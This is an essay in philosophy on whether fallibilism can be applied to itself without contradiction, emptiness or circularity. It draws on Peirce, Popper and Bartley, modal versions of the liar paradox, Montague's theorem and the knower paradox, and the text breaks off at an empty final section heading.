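# Can fallibilism assess itself? Self-reference, circularity and emptiness in a theory of fallible knowledge

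## What fallibilism says and why it must answer for itself

Fallibilism is the view that no belief is so well supported that it could not be false. It belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named the view in the late nineteenth century, Karl Popper built a philosophy of science around it in the twentieth, and most philosophers who now work on knowledge accept some version of it. But fallibilism is itself a belief, so if every belief could be wrong, fallibilism could be too. Critics have argued that such a theory contradicts itself, has no content, or can be supported only by circular reasoning.

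Unrestricted fallibilism covers every belief, from "it is raining" to the theorems of arithmetic. Restricted forms cover only some class of beliefs. Stephen Hetherington, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, gives the example of someone who thinks that beliefs from the senses are always open to error but that reasoning is sometimes infallible. On that view, physics is fallible but mathematics may not be. The self-reference problem mostly concerns the unrestricted form.

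It is easy to hear more in the definition than is there. A belief that could be false need not be false, and a fallibilist can think that nearly everything in a chemistry textbook is true. Nor does anyone have to feel doubtful. The claim is that a reasonable doubt is always available, however confident people in fact are. Deduction does not remove it. Hetherington imagines a man who believes that he is a living, breathing Superman and infers that he is alive. The premise entails the conclusion, but the man's grounds for the premise are poor, and the inference cannot make them better. (The word "fallible" can describe a proposition, a person or a method, and a good deal turns on which; in the definition above, the fallibility lies in the support that a belief has.)

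Scepticism, the view that nobody knows anything, follows from fallibilism only if we add a second premise, that knowledge requires support that rules out error. Most fallibilists reject that premise. Leite points out in the survey article *Fallibilism* that people ordinarily know who the President is, although their evidence seldom rules out that the President died in the past five minutes.

Relativism, the view that there is no truth beyond what some person or community accepts, is further still from fallibilism. To be mistaken is to believe something false, so a belief can be mistaken only if there is a truth beyond what people accept. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper at first thought that only proven or refuted sentences could be true or false. The logician Alfred Tarski then showed him a definition of truth under which a sentence can be true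 even if nobody has proved it. After that, Popper could hold that scientists aim at the truth and may well have reached it in places, but never have proof that they have.

### Peirce, Popper and the present use of the word

In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, Peirce argues that reasoning about matters of fact cannot give absolute certainty, because it always judges the make-up of a whole collection from a sample, and the unsampled part may be utterly unlike the rest. He also rejects other supposed sources of certainty. Revelation cannot provide it, because only reasoning could establish that a message is inspired. Supposedly innate truths, such as the axioms of geometry, have a poor historical record. Direct experience contains no error, but only because it affirms nothing, and by the time people examine it, it is past and they must rely on memory.

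Peirce was less definite about arithmetic. He wrote that fallibilism neither affirms nor denies that people can have sure knowledge of "the creations of their own minds", including the number system. Then he asked his audience how they knew that he was not a hypnotist who had talked them into "twice two is four", and whether they would stake a whole fortune on it against one cent. Cooke (2000), in *Charles S. Peirce's Universal Fallibilism*, reads him as a fallibilist about everything, including mathematics. The hypnotist question supports that reading, but the remark about our own creations fits a restricted reading better.

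Peirce thought that evidence supports theories, though never conclusively. Popper went further and denied that evidence ever shows a general theory to be true, or even probable. On his account, scientists learn by proposing conjectures, refuting them and replacing them with better ones, and the observation reports they use to refute conjectures are themselves provisional. Popper therefore opposed justificationism, the view that a person holds a belief rationally only if reasons support it.

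In current epistemology, "fallibilism" mostly refers to a thesis about knowledge. Leite's version is that, for some propositions, a person can know that the proposition is true even though she could have had exactly the same justification if it had been false. This is much weaker than unrestricted fallibilism, because someone could accept that some knowledge rests on evidence that does not entail its truth and still hold that other beliefs are infallible.

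It is now less clear how widely philosophers accept even this. In *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, Norton (2026) repeats Stewart Cohen's 1988 remark that acceptance of fallibilism is "virtually universal", and adds that so fractured a community can agree only because there are so many versions to agree on. Jessica Brown found in 2018 that infallibilist thinking was on the rise, and wrote a book against it. Kelp, Carter and Simion have replied in defence of infallibilism in *How to be an infallibilist*. David Lewis illustrated the view's appeal in 1996 with a sentence he offered as the fallibilist's own: "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possible sources of error." Lewis thought this still sounds wrong to anyone who hears it afresh. Norton has little patience with this intuition. He would drop truth from the definition of knowledge and let strong support suffice,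 because nobody can check whether a belief is true except by gathering more fallible evidence. Most fallibilists still require that a belief be true to count as knowledge.

### Why the theory has to meet its own standard

Self-application means counting a theory among the things it is about and judging it by its own standard. Unrestricted fallibilism can hardly refuse this, because it is about all beliefs, and anyone who accepts it believes it. Exempting it would also contradict it, since an infallible belief in fallibilism would be a counterexample. Peirce did not exempt it. He called the doctrine true "without claiming absolute certainty for it", and he described his historical evidence against innate certainties as very strong but not infallible.

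Someone who thinks that only empirical beliefs are fallible might argue that her own view is philosophical and therefore exempt, but that depends on what she bases it on. Much of the evidence in Hetherington's Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article comes from observation: lapses of memory, sensory illusions, and fallacies that most people mistake for valid reasoning. A fallibilism based on that evidence is at least partly an empirical belief, so it falls within its own scope.

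Popper gave a short example of how badly self-application can turn out, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, quotes the passage. Popper's target was an attitude he called uncritical rationalism, the refusal to accept anything that argument or experience cannot support. His argument goes like this:

1. According to the uncritical rationalist, people should discard any assumption that neither argument nor experience can support.
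2. This principle is itself an assumption, and neither argument nor experience can support it.
3. So anyone who follows the principle should discard it.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. There are plenty of arguments for listening to arguments, but they can persuade only someone who already gives arguments some weight, and the same goes for appeals to experience. Cíntora says explicitly that the principle fails by its own standard if begging the question in this way is a vice. Someone who accepts circular support could keep the principle.

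Popper called the principle inconsistent, which seems slightly too strong. If step 2 holds, the argument shows that nobody can both obey the principle and go on accepting it, but it does not show that the principle is bad advice about other assumptions. "Self-undermining" is the better word. A theory or method is self-undermining if applying it to itself gives its holder reason to abandon it or trust it less.

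Popper admitted the gap. Anyone who takes up the rationalist attitude has already adopted, without reasoning, a decision or habit of heeding reasons, which Popper called an "irrational faith in reason". He wanted to concede as little as possible, and he had a moral reason for going no further. He thought that putting emotion and passion above argument ends in violence, because it leaves people no other way to settle a dispute.

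The irrationalist can use this concession to reply with a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), which Popper's student William Bartley set out in 1962. The irrationalist argues that since logic forces everyone to make some irrational commitment, he may make whatever commitment he pleases, and so nobody has a right to criticize him for it. Bartley knew the pattern from the philosophy of religion, where defenders of faith would say that the rationalist, too, has to start somewhere.

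This inference is weak, because the fact that everyone has at least one unsupported commitment does not make all commitments equal. Popper's rationalist makes one, to heed argument and experience, while a dogmatist may make dozens, and the consequences can be very different. But pointing to consequences means giving reasons, and the irrationalist has not agreed that reasons should move him. Popper thought that nothing he could say would convince someone who accepted the barbaric consequences of fascism. So the *tu quoque* does not prove that anything goes, but it does let a person decline to argue and, by Popper's own account, be no worse off than the rationalist was at the start. That may be all the irrationalist wanted. Bartley's answer was to stop asking for support and to ask only that people hold every position, including this one, open to criticism.

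Unlike uncritical rationalism, fallibilism does not require us to discard whatever lacks conclusive support, and it was this requirement that made uncritical rationalism defeat itself. Applied to itself, fallibilism yields only the mild, perhaps suspiciously mild, conclusion that it lacks conclusive support, which Peirce was happy to grant.

### What a self-assessment has to risk

A self-assessment can fail by being contradictory, empty or circular. Critics usually start with contradiction, objecting that the fallibilist seems to be certain that nothing is certain. Peirce avoided the crude version of this objection by disclaiming such certainty, but subtler versions remain.

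The charge of emptiness is harder to answer. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos made it against Bartley, writing that there is little point in declaring every position criticizable without specifying what form the criticism might take. The claim that fallibilism might be wrong is open to the same charge until someone can describe how it could be wrong.

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) distinguishes two kinds of circularity. An argument is logically circular when its conclusion is one of its premises. It is epistemically circular when the conclusion is not among the premises but a person has to rely on the source under examination to accept them, as when someone checks whether eyesight is reliable by looking.

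A similar problem threatens even modest versions of fallibilism. Alexander (2017), in *Fallible reasons on behalf of fallibilism*, considers a person who has not decided whether to accept anything on reasons that fall short of certainty. A fallibilist offers her reasons for fallibilism, but these also fall short of certainty, so she should be undecided about them as well. Alexander concludes that good fallible reasons for fallibilism are still possible, and draws the wider lesson that nobody can defend their basic rational commitments without circularity. This lesson is close to the Münchhausen trilemma, the argument that every attempt at final justification ends in a regress, a circle or an arbitrary stop.

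A theory can assess itself without contradiction, and we can still learn nothing from the result. The assessment is non-trivial only if the theory could have failed it and at least one rival would fail by its own standard.

Suppose a fortune-teller asks her crystal ball whether it is reliable, and the word "yes" appears in the glass. The answer involves no contradiction, but it is worthless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts the reason given by Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. It is ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he will say he is whether or not it's true. Likewise, if "yes" would have appeared in the glass in any case, asking the ball could not have revealed that it was unreliable.

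A tarot reader can also ask her cards whether tarot is reliable and get a "yes". This matters most when two practices disagree. In *The Competing Practices Argument and Self-Defeat* (2012), Andy believes something because his tarot cards indicate it, and Betty believes the opposite because of her crystal ball. Whether Andy's belief is rational depends partly on whether he has good reason to think tarot reliable on the topic and crystal gazing not. A "yes" from his cards gives him no such reason, because Betty has a "yes" from her ball. Alston made a similar complaint about judging a practice by a track record that the practice itself supplies. He objected that any practice, "no matter how disreputable", can do well on such a test, when people wanted a way to tell the trustworthy sources from the others.

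Meeting both conditions is only a minimum. Suppose a fortune-teller decides each answer by tossing a coin, and tosses it again to find out whether coin-tossing is reliable. Her method meets both conditions, because the coin could come up "no" and about half of all rival coins would fail. She still learns nothing from a "yes", because a bad oracle is just as likely to give that answer as a good one.

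Popper's example at least shows that a theory can seem sensible and still fail by its own standard, as uncritical rationalism does. It is much less clear that fallibilism risked failing in this way. A rival who holds that some beliefs are infallible, including this one, also passes her own standard, and does so easily.

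## Three things "fallible" can describe: propositions, people and methods

The quickest argument against fallibilism fits in a sentence: if everything is fallible, so is fallibilism, so fallibilism is false. Step by step:

1. Every belief could be false.
2. Fallibilism is a belief.
3. So fallibilism could be false.
4. So fallibilism is false.

Peirce would have granted the first three steps. But step 4 follows only if we add the absurd premise that whatever could be false is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same mistake in some commentators on science, who reason that scientific theories are only theories, so they are fallible, and therefore false.

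RaGa__M (2019), in *can fallibilism itself be fallible*, a question on the website Philosophy Stack Exchange, instead concluded from step 3 that there is no fallibilism "that we should believe". That conclusion also needs the premise that people should believe only what could not be false, which fallibilists reject.

The quick refutation does have a better relative, though. Whether it works depends on what we are calling fallible.

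### Three definitions

Popper's writings contain all three uses of "fallible", as Artigas (1992) notes in *Conocimiento humano, fiabilidad y falibilismo*, and each needs its own definition:

- On the proposition reading, a proposition is fallible if it could be false.
- On the person reading, a believer is fallible in believing something if she could be wrong in believing it on the grounds she has.
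- On the method reading, a method is fallible if it sometimes delivers falsehoods, counting cases that nobody has tried yet.

The person reading concerns one belief at a time. Rönnedal (2022), in *The Paradox of Infallibility*, defines an infallible individual as someone for whom everything she believes is so. By that standard one false belief makes a person fallible, and hardly anyone would claim to have none. But someone who is wrong about her bank balance might still be unable to go wrong about something else, so "everybody is fallible" does not give us fallibilism. (Rönnedal's definition also contains no "could" on the side of the believer. Somebody who had only true beliefs by sheer luck would count as infallible.)

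Applying "fallible" to people causes trouble with necessary truths, which could not have been false. Since "2 + 2 = 4" cannot be false, nobody can be wrong in believing it, however bad her grounds. Leite states the problem in terms of entailment. On the usual definition, a justification is fallible if it does not entail the belief it supports. One statement entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false, so everything entails a necessary truth. A child who correctly guesses the answer to a sum therefore has an infallible justification, which can't be what fallibilists meant.

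The philosopher Susan Haack proposed a repair in 1979, which Migotti (2018) explains in *From Fallibilism to Foundherentism*. Even if a proposition is necessary, people can believe its negation. The child, for example, could have written "5". This condition seems right but slightly too easy to meet, because a stubborn person with a flawless proof could also believe the opposite, and that wouldn't count against the proof.

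The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests looking at how a belief in a necessary truth came about. The belief is fallibly justified if its justification reflects a more general way of thinking that can lead to false beliefs. For example, a child might repeat a sum she learned from an unreliable teacher who happened to get it right. Leite mentions another proposal, that a belief is fallible if it could have failed to be knowledge, but does not find it satisfying. People who speak of fallible knowledge in mathematics have in mind a gap between someone's grounds and the truth, but according to Leite, nobody has fully explained this gap.

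Combining these repairs gives a definition that is good enough. A believer is fallible on a question if she could have answered it wrongly while thinking in the same general way. "The same general way" is vague. A pupil who answers "four" when asked for two plus two may be both copying her teacher, which will sometimes lead her to a wrong answer, and following a rule of always saying "four" to that question, which never will. Still, the definition distinguishes a child who guesses from one who couldn't have answered wrongly.

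### Four beliefs

Suppose a mathematician publishes a two-hundred-page proof, the referees accept it, and ten years later a student finds a mistake on page 140. The theorem may still be true. The table compares this case with a simple sum, a person's belief that they exist, and a contingent law of physics.

| Belief | Could the proposition be false? | Could the believer have gone wrong on the question? | Does the method ever deliver falsehoods? |
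|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | No | Yes, though it is unlikely | Yes, people miscount and misremember |
| A theorem with a long, faulty proof | Not if the theorem is true | Yes | Yes, as this proof shows |
| "I exist" | Yes, she might never have been born | Only by denying it | Not if the method is just to believe it |
| Newton's law of gravitation | Yes, and strictly speaking it is false | Yes | Yes |

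Newton's law is fallible on every reading of the term. Norton holds in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025) that evidence from experience always leaves room for error about contingent matters.

If the theorem is true, it could not have been false, so on the proposition reading it was infallible even during the ten years when its only proof was invalid. This reading therefore does not measure how well anyone has supported a belief, which is what fallibilism was about. Unlike "2 + 2 = 4", "I exist" could have been false, so it is fallible on this reading, even though nobody can believe it falsely.

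### Why fallibilism cannot be about propositions

On the proposition reading, universal fallibilism is the claim that every proposition could be false. It is false, because "2 + 2 = 4" could not be. (Bartley denied that "criticizable" means "possibly false", so his version is not open to this objection as it stands.)

A self-application gives the same result without any arithmetic. This is the better relative of the quick refutation:

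1. Suppose that every proposition could be false.
2. Then this supposition could itself be false.
3. It would be false only if some proposition were necessary. So it is possible that some proposition is necessary.
4. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.
5. So some proposition is necessary, which contradicts step 1.

In symbols, with ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily", let P be ∀p ◇¬p. Then P implies ◇¬P, which amounts to ◇∃p □p. From this we get ∃p □p, which is ¬P. The user gnosticgnome, answering RaGa__M, reached step 3 and found the result odd but not contradictory. Step 4, which produces the contradiction, is a principle of S5, a standard system of modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity). The argument also assumes that the same propositions are available in every possible situation. Someone who doubts that arithmetic is necessary should find this argument more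 troubling than the one about "2 + 2 = 4".

Haack thought that the proposition reading might explain why Peirce hesitated over arithmetic. In Migotti's retelling of her argument, this reading takes fallibilism to mean that any proposition may be false. If "may" expresses logical possibility, there are no necessary truths, and a theory of human knowledge should not rule those out. If it means "for all we know", nobody knows anything, and fallibilism becomes scepticism. Haack avoids both results by taking fallibilism to be about people and their liability to error. People often make mistakes in arithmetic, and this has no bearing on whether its truths are necessary.

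In *Epistemology with a Knowing Subject* (1979), Haack then used the point against Popper, who wanted an "epistemology without a knowing subject", a theory of knowledge that sets aside the individual who knows or believes. She argued that a fallibilist has to give the knower a central place, because the knower is the one who can err.

If "fallible" describes people, fallibilism can still claim that someone thinking in her usual ways could have answered any question wrongly, with "I exist" as a possible exception. If "fallible" describes methods, fallibilism cannot claim that every method sometimes fails, because some, such as "believe only what follows from true premises", never do. The claim has to be about methods as people carry them out, since people can misjudge which premises are true and what follows from them. This version of the claim is compatible with the existence of necessary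 truths.

### Kvasz and Zeleňák's argument

Kvasz and Zeleňák (2009), in *A problem for Popper's fallibilism*, argue that fallibilism contradicts itself. They try to derive an infallible proposition from fallibilism, whereas Popper's critics usually point to some area where they think infallible knowledge is possible. Let F be "all propositions are fallible". Kvasz and Zeleňák argue that a fallibilist has to accept that "F is fallible" is infallible, which would make F false.

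A fallibilist can be led to that proposition as follows. (F applies to itself only because it covers every proposition, unlike liar-type sentences, which are about themselves in particular.)

1. Suppose that F is infallible.
2. Whatever is infallible is true, so F is true.
3. F covers every proposition, including F. So F is fallible.
4. This contradicts step 1, so F is not infallible. It is fallible.
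5. Steps 1 to 4 used only logic and the meaning of "fallible", so "F is fallible" could not have been false.
6. So "F is fallible" is infallible.
7. So there is an infallible proposition, and F is false.

Every step holds on the proposition reading. Step 5 relies on the ordinary principle that whatever logic alone can prove is necessary, and step 6 restates step 5, because "infallible" here means "could not be false". So F is false. This leaves no paradox, because a false proposition could be false, so "F is fallible" is still true.

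If "fallible" describes people, F is the claim that anyone could have answered any question wrongly. Steps 1 to 4 still work for someone who believes F. If she could not have been wrong about F, then F is true, which means she could have been wrong. But step 6 now has to mean that someone who accepts "F is fallible" because of this proof could not have been wrong, which does not follow from step 5. The proof may be valid, but she might have accepted an invalid one just as readily. The physicist David Deutsch, in *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), observes that if people were infallible about pure logic, nobody would fail a logic test.

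The fallibilist needs only a small possibility of error in this proof, though a critic could answer that the proof is only a few lines long. Popper allowed, in a passage that Artigas quotes, that the possibility of error may be small for some logical and mathematical proofs. But this proof depends on a word with three meanings, and people easily make mistakes in proofs of that kind.

The method reading gives a similar result. If people had reached F by a method that never fails, F would be true, and people would have no such method. So the method they did use is fallible. We reached that conclusion by deduction, which people also sometimes get wrong, so we have still found nothing infallible and step 6 fails again.

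The argument therefore works only on readings of "fallible" under which "2 + 2 = 4" already refutes fallibilism. These include the unrepaired person reading, where no one can be wrong in believing a necessary truth, so the whole multiplication table is infallible. On the repaired readings, a fallibilist can add that "F is fallible" is also a fallible claim, that this further claim is fallible too, and so on. She can believe F without completing this endless series.

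Another defence still applies "fallible" to propositions, but to fewer of them. Gerhard Vollmer, whom Artigas discusses, claims only that all synthetic statements are hypothetical. A synthetic statement is one that logic and the meanings of words do not settle, and a hypothetical one is either false, or true but unprovable. Suppose that Vollmer's claim is itself synthetic. If someone could prove it, it would be a true, provable synthetic statement, which the claim rules out. So nobody can prove it. This is consistent with the claim, which implies that it cannot itself be proved. Our proof that the claim is unprovable is not a counterexample, because it relies on logic alone, and Vollmer's claim does not cover what logic can settle.

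Logic and mathematics then fall outside the theory, which is a serious loss for anyone who wanted it to cover all beliefs. The restriction may suit Popper better, since Kvasz and Zeleňák themselves describe his fallibilism as the view that there is no certain *empirical* knowledge. Kudaka (2003), in *Zu den Kontroversen über den Fallibilismus*, found that objections to fallibilism tend to allege a contradiction, and that neither the German nor the English-language controversy had reached a conclusion.

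### Beliefs that are true whenever someone holds them

Descartes argued that even a supremely powerful deceiver could not make him wrong about "I exist", since the proposition is true whenever he thinks it. This argument, known as the *cogito* (Latin for "I think"), is a more serious problem for fallibilism than arithmetic is, because the repairs for necessary truths do not obviously help with it.

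Deutsch replies that someone's knowledge that she is thinking is really a memory of a moment ago, and memories can be false. He also argues that if a man thinks he is Napoleon, the person he thinks must exist does not exist. Neither reply seems to work. A woman with a false memory of thinking still exists, and so does the man who thinks he is Napoleon, though he is wrong about who he is.

Haack's reply is better. People can disbelieve propositions that guarantee their own truth. Willard-Kyle, in *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility* (2021), gives the example of someone who believes that he is a fictional character and, strictly speaking, does not exist. Such a person is mistaken, so people can be wrong about whether they exist. But the original point, that anyone who believes "I exist" is right, still holds.

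A fallibilist might add that the guarantee that "I exist" is true when believed has nothing to do with the believer's grounds. If a woman believes that she exists because a fortune-teller told her so, her belief cannot be false, but her reason for it is worthless. To have a good reason, she has to see that a belief needs a believer, and she could make a mistake in working that out. Still, nobody can falsely believe "I exist", so fallibilism without exceptions is false. It seems more straightforward to admit the exception and say that no belief is immune to error unless holding it makes it true. The loss is small, because very little else follows from "I exist".

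Willard-Kyle asks whether a guarantee of truth is enough to justify believing something. The view that it is enough, which he calls the "doctrine of infallibility", is that if someone knows that, necessarily, she would be right if she now believed a proposition, then it is rational for her to believe it. This seems obvious, since she would gain a true belief with no risk of a false one. It also fits a case from the literature in which a friendly demon makes a coin land whichever way a person believes it will. It seems fine for her to believe either "heads" or "tails", though she has no evidence for either.

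His counterexample uses beliefs about one's own beliefs. Suppose Anna knows from the timetable that her train leaves at noon. Suppose also, for now, that if a person thinks it irrational to believe something, then it is irrational for that person to believe it.

1. Anna considers the proposition "it is irrational for me to believe that my train leaves at noon".
2. If she believed this proposition, it would become true.
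3. So she knows that she could not be wrong in believing it.
4. By the doctrine of infallibility, she may believe it.
5. But believing it would spoil a perfectly good belief about the train for no reason, so she should not.

Several philosophers reject the supposition about irrationality because they think a belief can be rational even when its holder wrongly considers it irrational. Willard-Kyle therefore replaces "irrational" with "besmirched", which he defines as problematic to any degree. It is hard to deny that thinking badly of one's own belief is at least a slight blemish. If someone objects that the blemish is on the believer's whole set of beliefs rather than the one about the train, he runs the same argument about the whole set.

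Willard-Kyle also considers some ways to save the doctrine. We could exclude beliefs that make themselves true, but that would exclude Descartes's own example, "I am thinking". Excluding only beliefs that *cause* themselves to be true would let "I am thinking" back in, but not the coin belief, and it may not even keep out "besmirched", where the link is definitional. Or we could require that the person would also be wrong if she believed the opposite. That rule keeps "I exist" and excludes Anna's harmful belief, but Willard-Kyle again objects that it leaves the coin case unexplained. He grants that this case is disputed, and someone who thinks that nobody may simply pick "heads" could accept this last repair.

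Willard-Kyle says that people need not give up beliefs like "I exist". Fallibilists already held that a belief can be rational without being infallible. If he is right, an infallible belief can also fail to be rational, so an infallibilist who has found a belief that cannot be false still has to explain why anyone should hold it.

### An infallible source and a fallible reader

Infallibilists can also look for certainty outside the believer, in a scripture, an expert or a ruler that is never wrong. Deutsch argues against this in his essay, using the example of the Catholic doctrine that the pope is infallible when he speaks *ex cathedra* (under certain strict conditions).

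Deutsch imagines a believer who hears that the pope has declared *ex cathedra* that there is no force of gravity. She need not accept this from a tramp or an archbishop, because papal infallibility covers neither. It covers the pope's own recollections only if they too are *ex cathedra*. Even if she saw the declaration herself and checked it against a list of the official conditions, she could be wrong about whether the man was the pope, the list could contain a misprint, or her Latin could be poor. In the story, she has wandered into the wrong room at the Vatican and is watching a dress rehearsal, which she works out because she finds the officials' placeholder sentence absurd.

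The argument holds even if the pope is infallible. To learn from an infallible source, a person has to identify it, get access to what it says and interpret it, and she can make a mistake at any of these steps. Her belief may therefore be false even if the source never errs. She also has to use her own fallible reason before she can defer to the source. Deutsch adds at the end that, according to general relativity, gravity does not exert a force on falling objects, so the absurd sentence was arguably true.

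This is a good argument against the idea that an infallible source makes its readers infallible, but such a source would still be worth having if a reader could find it. Suppose that she misunderstands one statement in a hundred. If the source never errs, about one in a hundred of the beliefs she gets from it will be false. If the source is wrong one time in ten, about eleven in a hundred will be false, ignoring the rare cases where two mistakes cancel out.

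Deutsch would probably object to the numbers, since he holds that "nothing can infallibly tell you what is infallible, nor what is probable". But a fallible estimate can still be a good one. He also argues that a patient should ask only whether the proposed treatment has survived serious criticism, not whether she or her doctor is more likely to be right. That does not follow from the story about the pope. A patient who cannot judge the criticism herself may have good, fallible reasons to trust someone who can.

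## Sentences that say of themselves that they may be false

If every belief could be false, and this one is no exception, fallibilism can look like a relative of the liar paradox. The paradox arises from a sentence like this one:

L: L is not true.

Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then what it says is the case, so L is not true. This is a contradiction, so L is not true. But that is what L says, so L is true after all. Calling L neither true nor false does not remove the contradiction, because L would then not be true, which is again what it says.

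The paradox depends mainly on self-reference and on the rule that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says. For example, "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) splits this rule into "capture", the step from a sentence to the claim that it is true, and "release", the step back. The argument about L needs both, but some other notions obey only one. Release holds for knowledge, because whatever someone knows is true, but capture does not, because there are many truths that nobody knows.

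Self-reference is harmless by itself. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, gives the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short". Jack is then a true sentence about its own length. A general claim can also apply to itself without trouble. "All sentences are made of words", for example, is itself a sentence made of words.

General claims about truth need more care, because whether they are paradoxical can depend on what somebody else happens to say. In another of Kripke's examples, Jones remarks that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Usually we could check this by going through the assertions. But suppose that half of them are true and half false, apart from one more, in which Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, his remark is true if and only if it is false, and we couldn't tell this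 from its wording alone.

Unlucky facts about other beliefs can make "all beliefs are false" paradoxical, but not "all beliefs are fallible". Suppose every other belief is false. Then a belief that all beliefs are false is true if and only if it is false, as in the liar paradox. Suppose instead that every other belief is fallible. Nobody's belief that all beliefs are fallible can be infallible, as the first steps of Kvasz and Zeleňák's argument showed, so that belief is fallible too and the claim is true. If some other belief is infallible, the claim is false.

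### The possible liar

In 1970 the philosopher John Post, who also argued against Bartley, described a sentence that looks much more like fallibilism turned on itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* calls it the possible liar:

P: P is possibly false.

1. Suppose that P is false.
2. Then things are not as P says, so P is not possibly false.
3. Whatever is not possibly false is true. So P is true, which contradicts step 1.
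4. So P is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 used only logic and the definition of P, so P could not have been false.
6. So P is not possibly false. But P says that it is, so P is false, which contradicts step 4.

The steps up to and including step 4 are unproblematic. If we stopped there, P would be true but could have been false, like "it is raining" on a wet day. The problem arises at step 5, which moves from "we have proved it" to "it could not have been false". Logicians call this the rule of necessitation, and Kvasz and Zeleňák's argument against fallibilism also relied on it.

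Post himself relied on a slightly different premise, that if a statement entails its own negation, its negation is necessary. Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, finds this puzzling, because "if p, then not p" can hold merely because p happens to be false, without "not p" being necessary. This objection does not seem to apply to Post's premise, because entailment is stronger than an "if" that happens to hold. If p could not be true without "not p" also being true, then p could not be true at all.

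Parent also derives a contradiction without using the rule of necessitation. He assumes that the definition of P holds in every possible world. If P is true but possibly false, there is a world in which it is false, and he repeats steps 1 to 4 inside that world to show that it is true there. But this takes for granted that the same logic holds in the other world, which does much the same work as the rule. (According to *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023), the rule always holds in the usual possible-worlds semantics.)

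He concludes that the standard systems of modal logic themselves have a problem, since nothing in them forbids a definition like that of P. It seems simpler to say that these systems rule out such a definition. His derivation proves that no proposition is necessarily equivalent to the claim that it is not necessary, so P does not exist.

That answer works for propositions, but sentences are harder to dismiss. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct sentences in the language of arithmetic that are in effect about themselves. Anyone who treats "necessary" as a description of sentences, like "short", cannot dismiss P.

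### Montague's theorem and the knower

The logician Richard Montague proved in 1963 that the problem is a general one. Take any property X of sentences, and a theory that can describe its own sentences. Then these two rules contradict each other:

- If a sentence is X, things are as it says.
- If we have proved a sentence, it is X.

In symbols, the two rules are X⌜A⌝ → A and "from ⊢ A, infer ⊢ X⌜A⌝". Let G be the sentence "G is not X", so that G ↔ ¬X⌜G⌝. If G were X, then G would be true by the first rule, so G would not be X. Therefore G is not X. This is G itself, so we have proved G, and by the second rule G is X, which is a contradiction. Halbach and Horsten (2021) point out in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences* that the result applies to necessity, knowledge and various other notions.

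A paradox therefore needs a notion with a "yes" in both columns of this table.

| What we put for X | If a sentence is X, must it be true? | If we prove a sentence, must it be X? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes | Yes, if the proof is valid and uses only logic and definitions |
| Known | Yes | Arguably, if someone has understood the proof |
| Established beyond error | Yes | Not if people can go wrong in proofs |
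| Well supported | No | Usually |

With "necessary" for X, G is the possible liar. But a fallibilist who says that a belief is "possibly false" usually means that nobody has established it beyond error. Her version of the sentence is this:

R: Nobody has established R beyond error.

If somebody had established R beyond error, R would be true, and so nobody would have. Hence nobody has, and R is true. To get a contradiction, we would have to add that this proof establishes R beyond error. The fallibilist can refuse to add this, because she thinks that people sometimes go wrong even in short proofs. Her belief in R is then true, well supported and fallible, which is how she sees most of her other beliefs. An opponent who thinks that a short, careful proof puts its conclusion beyond error has to explain what is wrong with this one.

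We can judge whether the refusal is just a convenient dodge by using Susan Haack's three requirements for solving a paradox, which De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023) apply in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*. The solution must be consistent, there must be a reason to drop the premise apart from the fact that it leads to paradox, and the solution must block related paradoxes without severely restricting reasoning we want to keep. The fallibilist easily meets the first requirement, because if nobody has ever established anything beyond error, R is true and no contradiction follows. She also easily meets the second, because she believed that people make mistakes in proofs long before she heard of R. Whether she meets the third is less clear, because her refusal doesn't solve the liar, or P when "possibly" is the opposite of "necessarily", though people who aren't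 fallibilists face those problems too.

Knowledge is more awkward for the fallibilist. David Kaplan and Richard Montague discovered the knower paradox in 1960 while working on a puzzle about a teacher who announces a surprise test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version, "No one knows this very sentence". If anyone knew this sentence, it would be true, and then no one would know it. Therefore no one knows it, so it is true. But we have just proved it, and if proving it means that we know it, it is false.

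Most fallibilists think that people know many things, such as who the President is, on grounds much weaker than proof. So they can hardly object that a four-line proof is too risky to give anyone knowledge. A person can have a proof and still not know its conclusion. The encyclopedia article mentions a student who writes out a valid proof in an exam while only guessing that one of the rules is valid. But a reader who has followed the argument about the knower is not guessing.

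Halbach and Horsten have a better explanation. They think people infer knowledge from proof by way of belief. We have proved the knower sentence, so we justifiably believe it, and it is true, so we know it. The last step assumes that justified true belief is always knowledge, but Edmund Gettier gave counterexamples in 1963. In a standard case of the same kind, someone reads the right time off a stopped clock. So perhaps we justifiably and truly believe the knower sentence but do not know it.

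This is consistent, but less satisfying than the case of the clock, where we can see that the person was lucky. Nobody seems to be lucky here, and the only sign that knowledge is missing is the paradox itself. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* describes another way out, in which whatever the knower knows is still true, but the knower does not know this. But "whatever is known is true" is close to a definition, and people who understand the word "know" surely know it. According to de Vos and colleagues, there is still little consensus about how to solve the paradox.

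The last row of the table avoids these difficulties, because a well-supported sentence can be false. But suppose we add the principle that if a person justifiably believes that she does not justifiably believe something, then she is right. Halbach and Horsten note that this principle, together with the usual logical rules, brings the contradiction back, and they suggest that we could take this as evidence against the principle. A fallibilist has another reason to reject it, since people can be wrong about how good their reasons are, even when they have good evidence for their assessment.

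### An author who expects mistakes

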